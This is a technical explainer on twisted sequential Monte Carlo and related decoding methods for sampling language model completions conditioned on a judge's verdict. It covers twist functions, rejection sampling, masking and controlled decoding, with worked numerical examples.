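# Twisted sequential Monte Carlo for sampling language model completions conditioned on an outcome

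## Conditioning a language model on a judge's verdict

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo samples text from a language model under a condition on the finished text, for instance that it contains profanity or that a proof checker accepts it. The method grows many candidate texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. The final texts approximate those one would get by sampling the model repeatedly and keeping only the texts that meet the condition. The technique comes from computational statistics. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) brought it to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, using learned functions called twist functions to guide the sampling. They used it to sample undesirable outputs from a model, which helps with safety testing, to generate reviews with a chosen sentiment and to fill gaps in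 a text.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws an end marker or reaches a maximum length of T tokens. The resulting string s is a completion of the prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

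p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Here p is the base model, the pretrained model before any steering. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to factor a distribution over strings. It is the factorization that makes ordinary sampling easy, but it also causes most of the problems described below.

A judge's function φ scores a finished completion s, and this score defines the condition. In the simplest case, φ(s) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge may be a pattern match for a forbidden word, a proof checker, or a second language model with a written rubric. If the judge is uncertain, φ(s) can be the probability that it passes s. The conditioning is on the judge's verdict, which can differ from the property it stands for.

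### The posterior and the probability of the verdict

The distribution of the base model's completions given a pass is the posterior:

σ(s) = p(s)φ(s) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(s)φ(s) over all completions.

Z is the probability that a completion drawn from the base model passes. It is also called the partition function or normalizing constant. When φ is always 0 or 1, the posterior gives failing completions zero probability and multiplies the probability of each passing completion by 1/Z. The passing completions therefore keep their relative probabilities, which is why Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) chose this distribution as a training target in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*.

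For example, a model might write two-word completions whose first word is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. The second word is good with probability 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B, and is bad otherwise. The judge passes a completion when its second word is good.

| Completion | Base model p | Verdict | Among passing (σ) | Among failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good | 0.08 | pass | 0.4 | 0 |
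| A bad | 0.72 | fail | 0 | 0.9 |
| B good | 0.12 | pass | 0.6 | 0 |
| B bad | 0.08 | fail | 0 | 0.1 |

The probabilities in the two passing rows add up to Z = 0.20. The base model starts with A 80% of the time, but only 40% of the passing completions start with A, because a good second word rarely follows it.

Z depends on the prompt as well as the judge, and it can differ more than a hundredfold between prompts. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts. A Chinese character appeared in about 10% of the responses to a question about the mascot of the Tokyo Skytree, but in 0.35% of those to a request for a presentation on text-to-image models. The share of responses that mentioned ChatGPT ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 270 across the benchmark's three prompts for that behavior.

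### The base model as a mixture

Write σ⁻ for the distribution of failing completions, p(s)(1 − φ(s)) / (1 − Z). Adding the two groups back together in their original proportions returns the base model:

p(s) = Z σ(s) + (1 − Z) σ⁻(s)

*NFT* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2025) builds a training method on this identity. Since p is known and the pass rate is easy to estimate, a model of the passing answers determines a model of the failing ones. Failed attempts can therefore also serve as training data.

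The same split holds for a single next token, with one change. Let h be a prefix, the part of the completion generated so far, and let Z(h) be the chance that the completion passes if the base model generates the rest. Then for any next token x:

p(x | h) = Z(h) σ(x | h) + (1 − Z(h)) σ⁻(x | h)

The weight Z(h) now depends on the prefix h. Before the first word it is Z = 0.20, and the identity gives 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.80, which is the model's probability of A. The weight falls to 0.1 after A and rises to 0.6 after B. These values follow from Bayes' rule, which gives Z(h) = Z σ(h) / p(h), where σ(h) is the share of passing completions that begin with h and p(h) is the share of all completions that begin with h. For A this is 0.20 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.1.

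*Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for a mixture of any number of text distributions. Its example is a model trained on solutions from two search strategies. The correct next-token distribution blends the two strategies while the opening steps fit both, then puts all its weight on one once the prefix rules out the other. The same happens with a verdict. If the judge looks for profanity and the prefix already contains a swear word, Z(h) is 1 and the passing distribution matches the base model from there on.

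The identity no longer holds if the weight is the same at every token. In their practical training loss, Chen and colleagues treat each token as a separate unit to reduce noise and numerical instability, and they use the prompt's overall pass rate as the weight throughout. In the two-word example, the weight after A would be 0.2 instead of 0.1. Solving the identity for the failing distribution would then give a good second word a negative probability, (0.1 − 0.2) / 0.8 = −0.125. Their algorithm prevents negative values by setting a small positive minimum for the ratio concerned. The loss may still train a model well, but it no longer follows exactly from the split of whole completions.

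### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to sample from σ is to draw completions from the base model until one passes the judge. That completion is an exact sample from the posterior. If φ is a probability, accepting each completion s with probability φ(s) also gives exact samples.

Rejection sampling needs 1/Z draws on average for each accepted sample. In the two-word example that is 5 draws, with a 33% chance that the first five all fail. At Z = 10⁻⁵ it is 100,000 draws. Xun and colleagues used rejection sampling to get the reference samples for their benchmark, and they needed all 50 million of their responses to a prompt to collect about 500 examples of a behavior with that probability.

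Adaptive rejection sampling, the starting point for *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025), avoids some of the waste by recording failed strings and excluding them from later draws. In the two-word example, one failure of "A bad" would remove 0.72 of the probability and raise the pass rate from 0.20 to 0.20/0.28, or 71%, without changing the proportions among passing completions. In a long text, any single failed string has almost no probability, so the sampler has to exclude prefixes that rule out many strings at once. A hard rule of grammar provides such prefixes, but a verdict on tone or truthfulness seldom does.

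### Why the future matters

It would be far cheaper to draw from the posterior directly, one token at a time. The posterior does have next-token probabilities, and a short formula gives them:

σ(x | h) = p(x | h) × Z(hx) / Z(h)

where hx is the prefix with x appended. For the first word A this is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4. The base model supplies p(x | h) at once. Z(hx), however, is a sum over every way the text could continue, and the base model does not supply it. To choose the first word correctly, one must already know how often a good second word follows. Zhao and colleagues call the target non-causal for this reason.

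The number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text of T tokens that must end in the word "love". Computing the probability of that ending means summing over roughly V^T sequences, where V is the vocabulary size. If the judge is a neural network, its verdict also does not split into separate contributions from each token, so the sum cannot be simplified that way.

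*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing the exact probability of a condition can be hard even when the condition only fixes the text's length. The proof constructs a model whose first m tokens are fair coin flips, read as true-or-false values for the m variables of a logical formula. The model ends the text at the next token exactly when those values satisfy the formula. The probability that the text has length m + 1 is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. A method for computing this probability exactly could therefore count the satisfying assignments of any such formula, which is #P-hard and believed to have no efficient algorithm.

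Other conditions are easy to impose. To require a certain opening, we can write it and let the model continue. If the next token depended only on a small summary of the past, as in a Markov chain, we could also compute Z(h) for every state by working backward from the end, at least for regular conditions such as a fixed length. A general language model has no such summary. But the theorem only covers exact computation in the worst case, so good approximations of Z(h) may still be possible on ordinary text. Twist functions are learned approximations of Z(h).

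### Distance from the posterior

When a sampler is only approximate, we need to measure how far its distribution q is from the posterior σ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can be computed in two directions. Forward KL, KL(σ‖q), is the average of log(σ(s)/q(s)) over completions s drawn from the posterior. It is large when the sampler rarely or never produces some of the completions found in the posterior. Reverse KL, KL(q‖σ), is the average of log(q(s)/σ(s)) over completions drawn from the sampler, so it is large when the sampler produces completions that are very unlikely under the posterior. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that q and σ assign to each completion. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

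For the two-word example, with natural logarithms:

| Sampler | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.61 | infinite | 0.80 |
| Always "B good" | infinite | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| "B good" 95%, "A good" 5% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The base model can produce every completion in the posterior, but it can also produce completions that fail, and reverse KL is infinite if even one failure is possible. A sampler that only produces "B good" never fails, and its reverse KL is modest even though it misses 40% of the posterior. Kruszewski and colleagues describe forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. A model trained on reverse KL can concentrate on a few likely answers with little penalty. Almost any neural sampler sometimes fails, so Xun and colleagues compute both divergences only on its passing outputs and report the pass rate separately.

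Conditioning on a pass is also the smallest change to the base model, measured by KL divergence, that guarantees a pass. For any distribution q that always passes, KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖σ) − log Z, which reaches its minimum of −log Z when q is the posterior σ. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows this in detail. In the example, the minimum is log 5, or 1.61, while always producing "B good" gives a KL divergence of 2.12.

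### The same target in reinforcement learning

Many applications start from a reward r(s), a number that measures how good a completion is, instead of a verdict. Setting φ(s) = exp(βr(s)) turns the reward into a judge's function, and a larger β gives the reward more weight. This φ can exceed 1, in which case it is not a probability and its normalizing constant, Zβ, is not the chance of a pass. Rejection sampling then requires dividing φ by its largest possible value, which may not be known. If β = 1 and r(s) is the logarithm of the probability that the judge passes s, then φ(s) equals that probability, as in the earlier definition.

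Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that a standard way to fine-tune language models aims at the same kind of posterior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model q to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(q) = average of r under q − (1/β) KL(q‖p)

Let σβ be the distribution proportional to p(s) exp(βr(s)). Substituting it into the definition of KL gives J(q) = (1/β) [log Zβ − KL(q‖σβ)]. The first term does not depend on q, so maximizing J means minimizing the reverse KL to σβ, and the best q is σβ. (Korbak and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty, so they write exp(r/β).) *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof, traces the result to earlier work on control as inference, and notes that the algebra is the same as in variational inference,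 the standard technique of fitting a simple distribution to a posterior.

Without the penalty, any model that always passes gets the maximum score, so one that always outputs "B good" scores as well as the full posterior. With a 0-or-1 reward and a finite β, the target still includes some failing completions. Dymetman gives its pass rate as Ze^β / (1 − Z + Ze^β). A pass rate of 90% in the two-word example requires a β of about 3.58, which multiplies the weight of each passing completion by 36. As β grows, the target approaches σ.

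Training may not reach the shared target σ, because the network may be unable to represent it. In Dymetman's example, a string of three symbols passes if the first and last match, which nine strings do, and the model being trained chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. At β = 10 the trained model puts 97% of its probability on one of the nine strings, and as β increases its total variation distance from σ settles near 0.67. Other parameter values of the same model reduce the distance to about 0.37, so the gap is due partly to the objective and partly to the model's small size. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute a similar loss of variety in large reasoning models to reverse KL. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reverse KL also helps models retain more of what they knew before this training. Both claims can be true, since a model can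 keep its skills on other tasks while giving fewer distinct answers to one prompt.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that choosing the posterior and approximating it are separate problems, and that either can go wrong on its own. Fine-tuning approximates the posterior by changing the model's weights. The alternative is to keep the base model unchanged and sample from it differently. Rejection sampling is the simplest method of this kind, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo is a more elaborate one.

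## Twist functions as estimates of the outcome's probability

A twist function ψ takes a partial completion and returns a nonnegative number. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses this number to decide which partial completions to continue, so the number should reflect how likely the finished text is to pass. The ideal twist is Z(h) from the previous section, the chance of a pass if the base model writes everything after the prefix h. Zhao and colleagues call this the optimal twist, ψ*(h).

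### The optimal twist and its recursion

If finished completions are to follow the posterior σ, their prefixes must follow it too. The target for a prefix h is therefore σ(h), the share of passing completions that begin with h. Write each such completion as hc, where c is the continuation. The base model gives it the probability p(h) p(c | h), so adding up the passing completions gives

σ(h) = p(h) ψ*(h) / Z, where ψ*(h) is the sum of p(c | h) φ(hc) over all continuations c.

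The sum weights the value of φ for each possible continuation by the base model's probability of that continuation, so it is the probability of a pass given h. Before the first token it equals Z, and for a finished completion s it equals φ(s). If φ is exp(βr) instead of a probability, the same derivation holds, but ψ* is the average of φ over the continuations and can exceed 1.

Any continuation consists of a next token x and whatever follows it. Grouping the terms of the sum by x gives a one-step recursion:

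ψ*(h) = sum over x of p(x | h) × [sum over c of p(c | hx) φ(hxc)] = sum over x of p(x | h) ψ*(hx)

The twist of a prefix is thus the average of the twists one token later, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. In the two-word example, ψ*(A) = 0.1 and ψ*(B) = 0.6, and their weighted average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, which is Z. This recursion alone does not determine the twist, since a function that equals 1 everywhere also satisfies it. The verdicts on finished texts fix the twist's values there, and the recursion then determines its values on shorter prefixes. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, treat the recursion as a Bellman equation, the control-theory term for such a relation. They judge a learned twist by its Bellman error, the amount by which it violates the recursion.

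Dividing σ(hx) by σ(h) gives the posterior's next-token formula from the previous section, now written with ψ*:

σ(x | h) = p(x | h) ψ*(hx) / ψ*(h)

These probabilities add up to one because of the recursion. After A, for example, the word "good" has probability 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1 and "bad" has probability 0. When we multiply the probabilities of all the steps in a completion, every intermediate twist cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, which leaves p(s)φ(s)/Z. A sampler with access to ψ* would therefore draw exact posterior samples one token at a time, without rejecting any.

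Only the ratios between twist values for prefixes of the same length matter, because normalizing removes any common factor. A and B could have the values 1 and 6 instead of 0.1 and 0.6, or the values of σ(h)/p(h), which are 0.5 and 3. Zhu and Lu point out that some training methods learn σ(h)/p(h) by comparing prefixes of passing texts with prefixes of ordinary ones. A twist learned this way ranks prefixes correctly, but we need to find the common factor to convert it to a pass rate.

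The outcome can also be a specific passage instead of a pass. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the base model must write 15 tokens that lead into a given passage of 10 tokens. Here ψ*(h) is the probability that the passage comes next, averaged over the ways the base model might complete the 15 tokens from h. They feed the passage to the twist network as a second input, so one network works for all passages.

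### Intermediate targets

A learned twist only approximates ψ*. For each length t, Zhao and colleagues define a distribution over prefixes that the sampler should match at that point, called the twisted intermediate target:

π_t(h) = p(h)ψ(h) / Z_t for t < T, and π_T(s) = p(s)φ(s) / Z for finished completions

Here Z_t is the sum of p(h)ψ(h) over all prefixes of length t. With the optimal twist, π_t(h) equals σ(h) and every Z_t equals Z. An inexact twist shifts the targets. If it gave A the value 0.2 instead of 0.1, A's share of the first target would be 0.16/0.28, or 57%, instead of 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove that each target is the distribution of shortened texts from the next target only when all the targets match the posterior.

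Errors in the intermediate targets are tolerable because the sampler's importance weights correct for the difference between each target and the next. The last target determines which distribution the samples approach as the number of particles K grows, so it must contain the judge's function φ itself, not a learned approximation.

Suppose a learned twist scored passing completions in the example at 1 but failing ones at 0.05 instead of 0. If the last target used this twist, the failing completions would have a weight of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 against 0.20 for the passing ones, so one sixth of the samples would fail. Adding particles would only bring the sampler closer to this wrong distribution. If the last target uses φ instead, a poor twist makes the sampler less accurate for a given K, but the sampler still converges to the correct distribution as K grows, provided the twist is not zero on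 any prefix that can still lead to a pass. If ψ(A) were 0, the sampler would drop every text beginning with A before the judge could score it.

### Value functions, prefix scorers and process reward models

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward under a given policy. For text, the state is the prefix and the policy is the model that writes the rest. With φ as the reward, ψ*(h) is the value of h under the base model. Several related functions also score prefixes, and they can differ from ψ* most when a prefix is sound but the base model rarely completes it well.

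The two-word example can represent such a case if the completions are solutions to a mathematics problem, where A opens with a correct but laborious method and B with an easy one. The base model reaches a correct solution from A only one time in ten. The table gives the scores of four functions and the share of A that results when we multiply each function by the base model's probabilities and normalize. The figures for the stronger model are invented for illustration.

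| Function used as the twist | A | B | Resulting share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal twist | 0.1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Pass rate of a stronger model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 69% |
| Pass rate of a perfect solver | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Correctness of the step taken | 1 | 1 | 80% |

Only the optimal twist gives each prefix its share under the posterior. It scores A at 0.1, the base model's chance of success from there, even though a sampler that follows the posterior finishes every text successfully, including those that start with A. The base model's chance is the right score because the posterior keeps successful texts in the proportions in which the base model produces them, and the base model produces few from A. Using the success rate of an improved policy instead would yield too many laborious solutions.

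The soft value function does describe an improved policy and still contains the same information as the twist. It belongs to the setting with a reward r and φ = exp(βr), where Zhao and colleagues define it, for a prefix h, as

V(h) = (1/β) log ψ*(h)

Applying the previous section's identity for J(q) to the text after h shows that V(h) is the maximum, over all continuation policies, of the average reward minus the KL penalty for departing from the base model. Because of this penalty, V(h) is lower when the base model is less likely to succeed after h. With β = 3.58, which gives a pass rate of 90% in the example, the optimal twists are 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 = 4.5 for A and 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 = 22 for B. The soft values are 0.42 for A and 0.86 for B.

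To use a soft value V as a twist, we convert it to exp(βV). This gives A its correct share of this target, 45%. Using V itself as the twist would give A 66%, and the error grows with β. As β increases, both soft values approach 1, so the two prefixes look almost equally good, even though the ratio of their twists approaches six.

Mudgal and colleagues (2023) use the name "prefix scorer" for the twist in their work on controlled decoding. They also learn the expected value of φ under the base model, but one of their decoding methods keeps the highest-scoring of K candidates. Zhao and colleagues note that maximizing does not sample from the posterior even when the scores are exact. In the example, with many candidates, it would almost always keep B and so rarely produce the 40% of passing completions that start with A.

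The term "process reward model" covers more than one kind of function. It usually means a network that scores partial solutions to a reasoning problem. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, formalize it as an approximation of the expected final reward under the base model, which makes it an approximate twist. They add that practitioners without a suitable trained network may use another language model as a judge, or a language model's log-probabilities. Such a judge may well rate whether the steps so far are correct, and would then give A the highest score. Conversely, if the final reward depends only on the answer, a prefix with a harmless error has a low correctness score but a high optimal twist.

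A process reward model that is a poor twist may still work well for finding correct answers. On the mathematics benchmarks Math500 and AIME, Golowich and colleagues estimated the divergence between the targets defined by their process reward models and the true targets. Accuracy was often higher when the divergence was larger. They did not establish why. One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on how often the answers are right, not on whether the correct solutions appear in the same proportions as in the base model.

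### Origins in particle filtering

Statisticians developed twisting for state-space models, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and each step produces a noisy observation. In aircraft tracking, for instance, the position is the hidden state and the radar echo is the observation. A particle filter simulates many possible histories of the state and favors those that fit the observations. Sampling text conditioned on a verdict has the same structure. The prefix is the state, and the verdict is the only observation, which comes at the end.

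An ordinary particle filter uses the observations up to the current step, although later ones also carry information about the present. Briers, Doucet and Maskell (2009), in *Smoothing algorithms for state–space models*, start from a formula for including them:

p(state | all observations) ∝ p(state | earlier observations) × p(present and later observations | state)

The last factor, known as the backward information filter, corresponds to the optimal twist. Like ψ*, it can be computed by recursion backward from the last observation. The formula was already decades old, but it could be computed exactly only in simple cases, such as models with finitely many states or with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise.

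Particles cannot approximate the backward factor directly because it is not a probability distribution over states. Its values need not add up to one (in the example, 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7), and over a continuous range of states the total can be infinite. Briers and colleagues multiply the factor by a user-chosen artificial density and normalize the product to get a distribution. They approximate that distribution with particles that run backward in time, then divide out the artificial density when they combine the two parts.

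Whiteley and Lee (2012), in *Twisted particle filters*, took the word "twisting" from the study of rare events, where it means reweighting the transitions of a random process by certain nonnegative functions. *An Introduction to Twisted Particle Filters and Parameter Estimation* (2015) also points to a closely related idea in earlier work on branching processes. Whiteley and Lee asked how to move a fixed number of particles to best estimate the probability of a long series of observations, which is the counterpart of Z. With standard filters, the relative variance of this estimate typically grows exponentially with the length of the series. They proved that essentially only one way of moving the particles avoids this growth. It reweights the joint move of the whole particle set by a function that compares how likely each state is with and without knowledge of future observations. In their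 resulting algorithm, one randomly chosen particle makes a twisted move at each step and the others move as usual.

*The iterated auxiliary particle filter* (Guarniero, Johansen and Lee, 2015) twists the model instead, so that every particle makes twisted moves. It multiplies each transition probability by ψ, normalizes, and adjusts the weights to compensate. The added factors cancel over the whole series, so any positive ψ gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of the observations. With the optimal ψ*, the estimate is exact even with a single particle. Since ψ* usually can't be computed, the method learns an approximation in rounds. Each round runs the filter with the current twists, then uses the recursion to fit new twists to the particles, working from the last step back to the first.

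Normalizing a twisted transition requires an integral over all possible next states. Guarniero and colleagues keep this integral solvable by restricting the transitions to mixtures of Gaussians and the twists to mixtures of Gaussians plus a constant. In a language model, the integral becomes a sum over the vocabulary, so the twist can be any neural network that scores all possible next tokens at once.

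Heng, Bishop and colleagues (2017) prove in *Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* that the optimal twists solve a KL control problem, which links twists to value functions. They learn the negative logarithm of the twist by least squares, which is more stable than fitting the twist directly. In each new round, they fit a correction to the current twist's remaining error and multiply the twist by it. Their method also covers problems without a time series, for which they construct a sequence of distributions from a simple one to the target.

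An example with 3,000 counts of active neurons from a neuroscience experiment shows the benefit. At abrupt changes in the data, the effective sample size of an ordinary filter with 1,024 particles fell below 20% of the particles, because the filter moved them without regard to the new data. A twist with three coefficients per time step approximated the optimal one well and captured the abrupt changes. *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) adapts the method to learn twists while the data are still arriving.

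### Particle methods for language models without learned twists

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies particle methods to language models, using scoring rules that the user writes by hand. The system runs a short program that defines how to extend a text and score each extension. It caches the network's calculations so that particles with the same beginning can share them. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that it needs about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that looks for the most probable completions.

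In one example from Lew and colleagues, a model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Token masking, the simple approach, sets the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero. It led the model to write fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which don't yet break the rule but have no natural ending within five letters. Lew and colleagues keep the mask but multiply a particle's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed, so a prefix that leaves the model few acceptable ways to continue loses weight.

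In the two-word example, masking "bad" would produce "A good" 80% of the time. The correction multiplies the weight by 0.1 after A and by 0.6 after B, which restores the posterior's 40% and 60%. These factors equal the optimal twists because only one token remains. In a longer text, each factor covers a single token and takes effect only after the model has generated the prefix. A twist would lower the weight of an unpromising prefix earlier, when the sampler first compares A with B.

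Hand-written rules also need a condition that a program can check before the text is complete. Older look-ahead filters have the same problem. Guarniero and colleagues describe these filters as twists that account for only the next k observations. When the only observation is a verdict on the finished text, such a twist is constant and gives no guidance until k tokens before the end. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate the verdict from any prefix.

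## Reweighting one token at a time

A twist function can guide a language model even when the sampler generates only one text. At each step, the sampler adjusts the base model's next-token probabilities using the twist function's score, then picks a token. We call this greedy token reweighting because the sampler returns the finished text without any later correction.

Reweighting one token at a time can refer to three procedures. Masking bans or penalizes tokens based on their visible effect on the text so far. Maximizing picks the token with the highest predictor score. Sampling draws each token in proportion to its base model probability multiplied by a prediction of the final verdict. The table applies all three to the two-word example, in which 40% of the passing completions start with A.

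| Procedure | Share of A | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking "bad" | 80% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Taking the largest p × ψ* | 0% | infinite | 0.51 |
| Sampling from p × ψ* | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling from p × ψ, with ψ(A) = 0.3 | 67% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

All four samplers pass the judge every time, so their pass rates do not reveal the differences.

### Masking what is visible now

The sampler masks out the tokens that would break a rule, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Developers use this method to make models write valid JSON or database queries. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the OpenAI API and the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar among the systems that rely on it.

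In the two-word example, masking "bad" leaves A at 80% because the mask acts only on the second word. Penalizing "bad" instead of masking it also leaves A at 80%, and it lets some failing texts through.

The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five random bits and a grammar that accepts 00000 and every string starting with 1. The grammar accepts 17 strings, all equally likely under the model, so the posterior gives each a probability of 1/17. Masking allows either bit in the first position but forces four more zeros after a 0, so it produces 00000 half the time.

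Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities only if ψ* has the same value for every allowed token. Otherwise, the forward KL at that step is the average of log(ψ*(hx)/m) over next tokens drawn from the posterior, where m is the average of ψ* over next tokens drawn by masking. At the first word of the example, m is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.4 log(0.1/0.2) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. This is the whole divergence in the table, because the mask leaves only one choice for the second word.

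Nie and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between masking and the posterior on Qwen3-8B, an open model. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, and was 0.996 for strings of 16 balanced parentheses nested at most three deep. The parentheses are an extreme case because, without a mask, the model would write a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

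Masking also doesn't ensure that the text will be finished by the maximum length. As Dang and colleagues point out, a model writing JSON can keep opening braces, each valid, until it has no room left to close them. They fix this by banning any token after which no valid text fits into the remaining length. The stricter mask prevents unfinished texts, but it still treats a token with many likely completions the same as one with a single unlikely completion.

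These distortions need not reduce accuracy on tasks with one right answer. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared masked and unmasked generation on open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and required format for both. Masking matched or improved accuracy, with gains of up to 17.4%. They attribute most earlier reports of harm from masking to comparisons that used different prompts and formats.

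Their proof holds the model's reasoning fixed and considers only the final answer. If the mask allows the right answer, rescaling never lowers that answer's probability. Masking can therefore improve on the base model and still be far from the posterior. If "B good" were the only right answer in the example, the base model would give it 12% of the time, masking 20% and the posterior 60%.

### Taking the highest score

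With the optimal twist, p × ψ* is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B. A sampler that takes the larger value writes "B good" every time. This lack of variety comes from maximizing, since the predictor is already perfect here.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) uses a milder version that repeatedly chooses among K short continuations from the base model. If each continuation is one word, the text starts with A only when all K candidates are A, which has probability 0.8^K. This is 64% for K = 2, 41% for K = 4 and 3% for K = 16. The value at K = 4 is close to the posterior by coincidence.

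Maximizing can still be the better choice if the goal is a high reward. When Mudgal and colleagues guided a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model toward longer replies, choosing among 6 short continuations at a time gave about the same length as choosing the best of 50 complete replies, at a similar KL divergence from the base model. When they guided it toward helpful and harmless dialogue, choosing among continuations won substantially more comparisons with the base model, while sampling one token at a time improved little on other training methods.

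### Sampling with a predictor of the outcome

The remaining procedure uses the posterior's next-token formula with a learned twist in place of the optimal one:

q(x | h) = p(x | h) ψ(hx) / N(h), where N(h) is the sum of p(x | h) ψ(hx) over all next tokens x

This distribution is called the twisted model. If ψ is the optimal twist ψ*, N(h) equals ψ*(h) and the samples follow the posterior exactly. If ψ(A) is 0.3 instead of 0.1 and all other twists are correct, the products are 0.24 for A and 0.12 for B, so two thirds of the texts start with A. Zhao and colleagues use the same distribution to extend their particles.

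In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) derived this rule from Bayes' theorem and trained a classifier to supply ψ. The classifier predicts from a prefix whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, even if the prefix does not have it yet. In one sample about space, FUDGE generated the phrase "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of words defining the topic, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was.

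Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, received the first line of each couplet and had to write a second line that kept the meter, rhymed and ended a sentence. The base model never succeeded. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. A separate model rated the lines for grammaticality, and the average score fell from 0.52 for the base model to 0.44 for FUDGE. This drop does not by itself indicate a sampling error, because exact samples from the posterior may also be less grammatical when the condition is this strict.

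In practice, FUDGE departs from the formula by considering only the 200 most likely next tokens and, for the couplets, by multiplying the outputs of separate predictors for meter, rhyme and sentence ending. Multiplying them is correct only if the three properties are independent given the prefix. Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE cannot guarantee that a completion has the attribute, because its predictions are approximate and it ignores less likely tokens.

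A classifier that takes a whole prefix as input has to run once for every candidate token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a small language model trained on labeled texts. A code placed before the text determines which of two classes the model imitates, such as positive or negative reviews. Bayes' rule then turns the token probabilities under the two codes into the probability of the desired class for every candidate token, so each step needs only two runs of the small model.

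GeDi raises the class probability to a power greater than 1 to steer more strongly. In the two-word example, squaring the optimal twists would reduce the share of A from 40% to 10%. GeDi also removes tokens with a low class probability. In the experiments, it then chose the most likely remaining token, with a penalty for repetition, instead of sampling. Krause and colleagues describe these choices as heuristics that worked well in practice.

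The token-by-token version of controlled decoding samples each token x with probability proportional to p(x | h) exp(λV(hx)), where V is the average reward if the base model writes the rest and λ sets the strength. This rule is optimal for an objective that weighs the next token's gain in expected reward against the KL penalty for that token alone. Sampling whole texts from the posterior requires the average of exp(λr), where r is the reward of the finished text, and this differs from exp(λV). If a pass earns a reward of 1 in the example and λ is 10, controlled decoding starts with A about 3% of the time, while the posterior for this reward starts with A 40% of the time.

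### How errors compound

If the predictor's errors make the next token 5% too likely at each of 100 steps along one completion, the completion becomes 1.05^100, or about 131, times as likely as it should be, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. To keep the completion's probability less than 10% too high, the error per step would have to stay below about 0.1%. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each step were randomly 5% too high or too low, the completion's probability would typically be off by a factor of only about 1.65 after 100 steps.

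*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the errors do not cancel. The base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the judge passes any string without a c. The twist is correct unless the last letter is a, when it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the twist is always within 10% of the correct value, but the sampler picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 100 a's becomes about 105 times too likely.

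They prove that the total variation distance in this example grows at least in proportion to ε√T until it reaches a constant size. For ε = 0.1, a normal approximation gives a distance of about 0.19 at 100 letters and 0.98 at 10,000.

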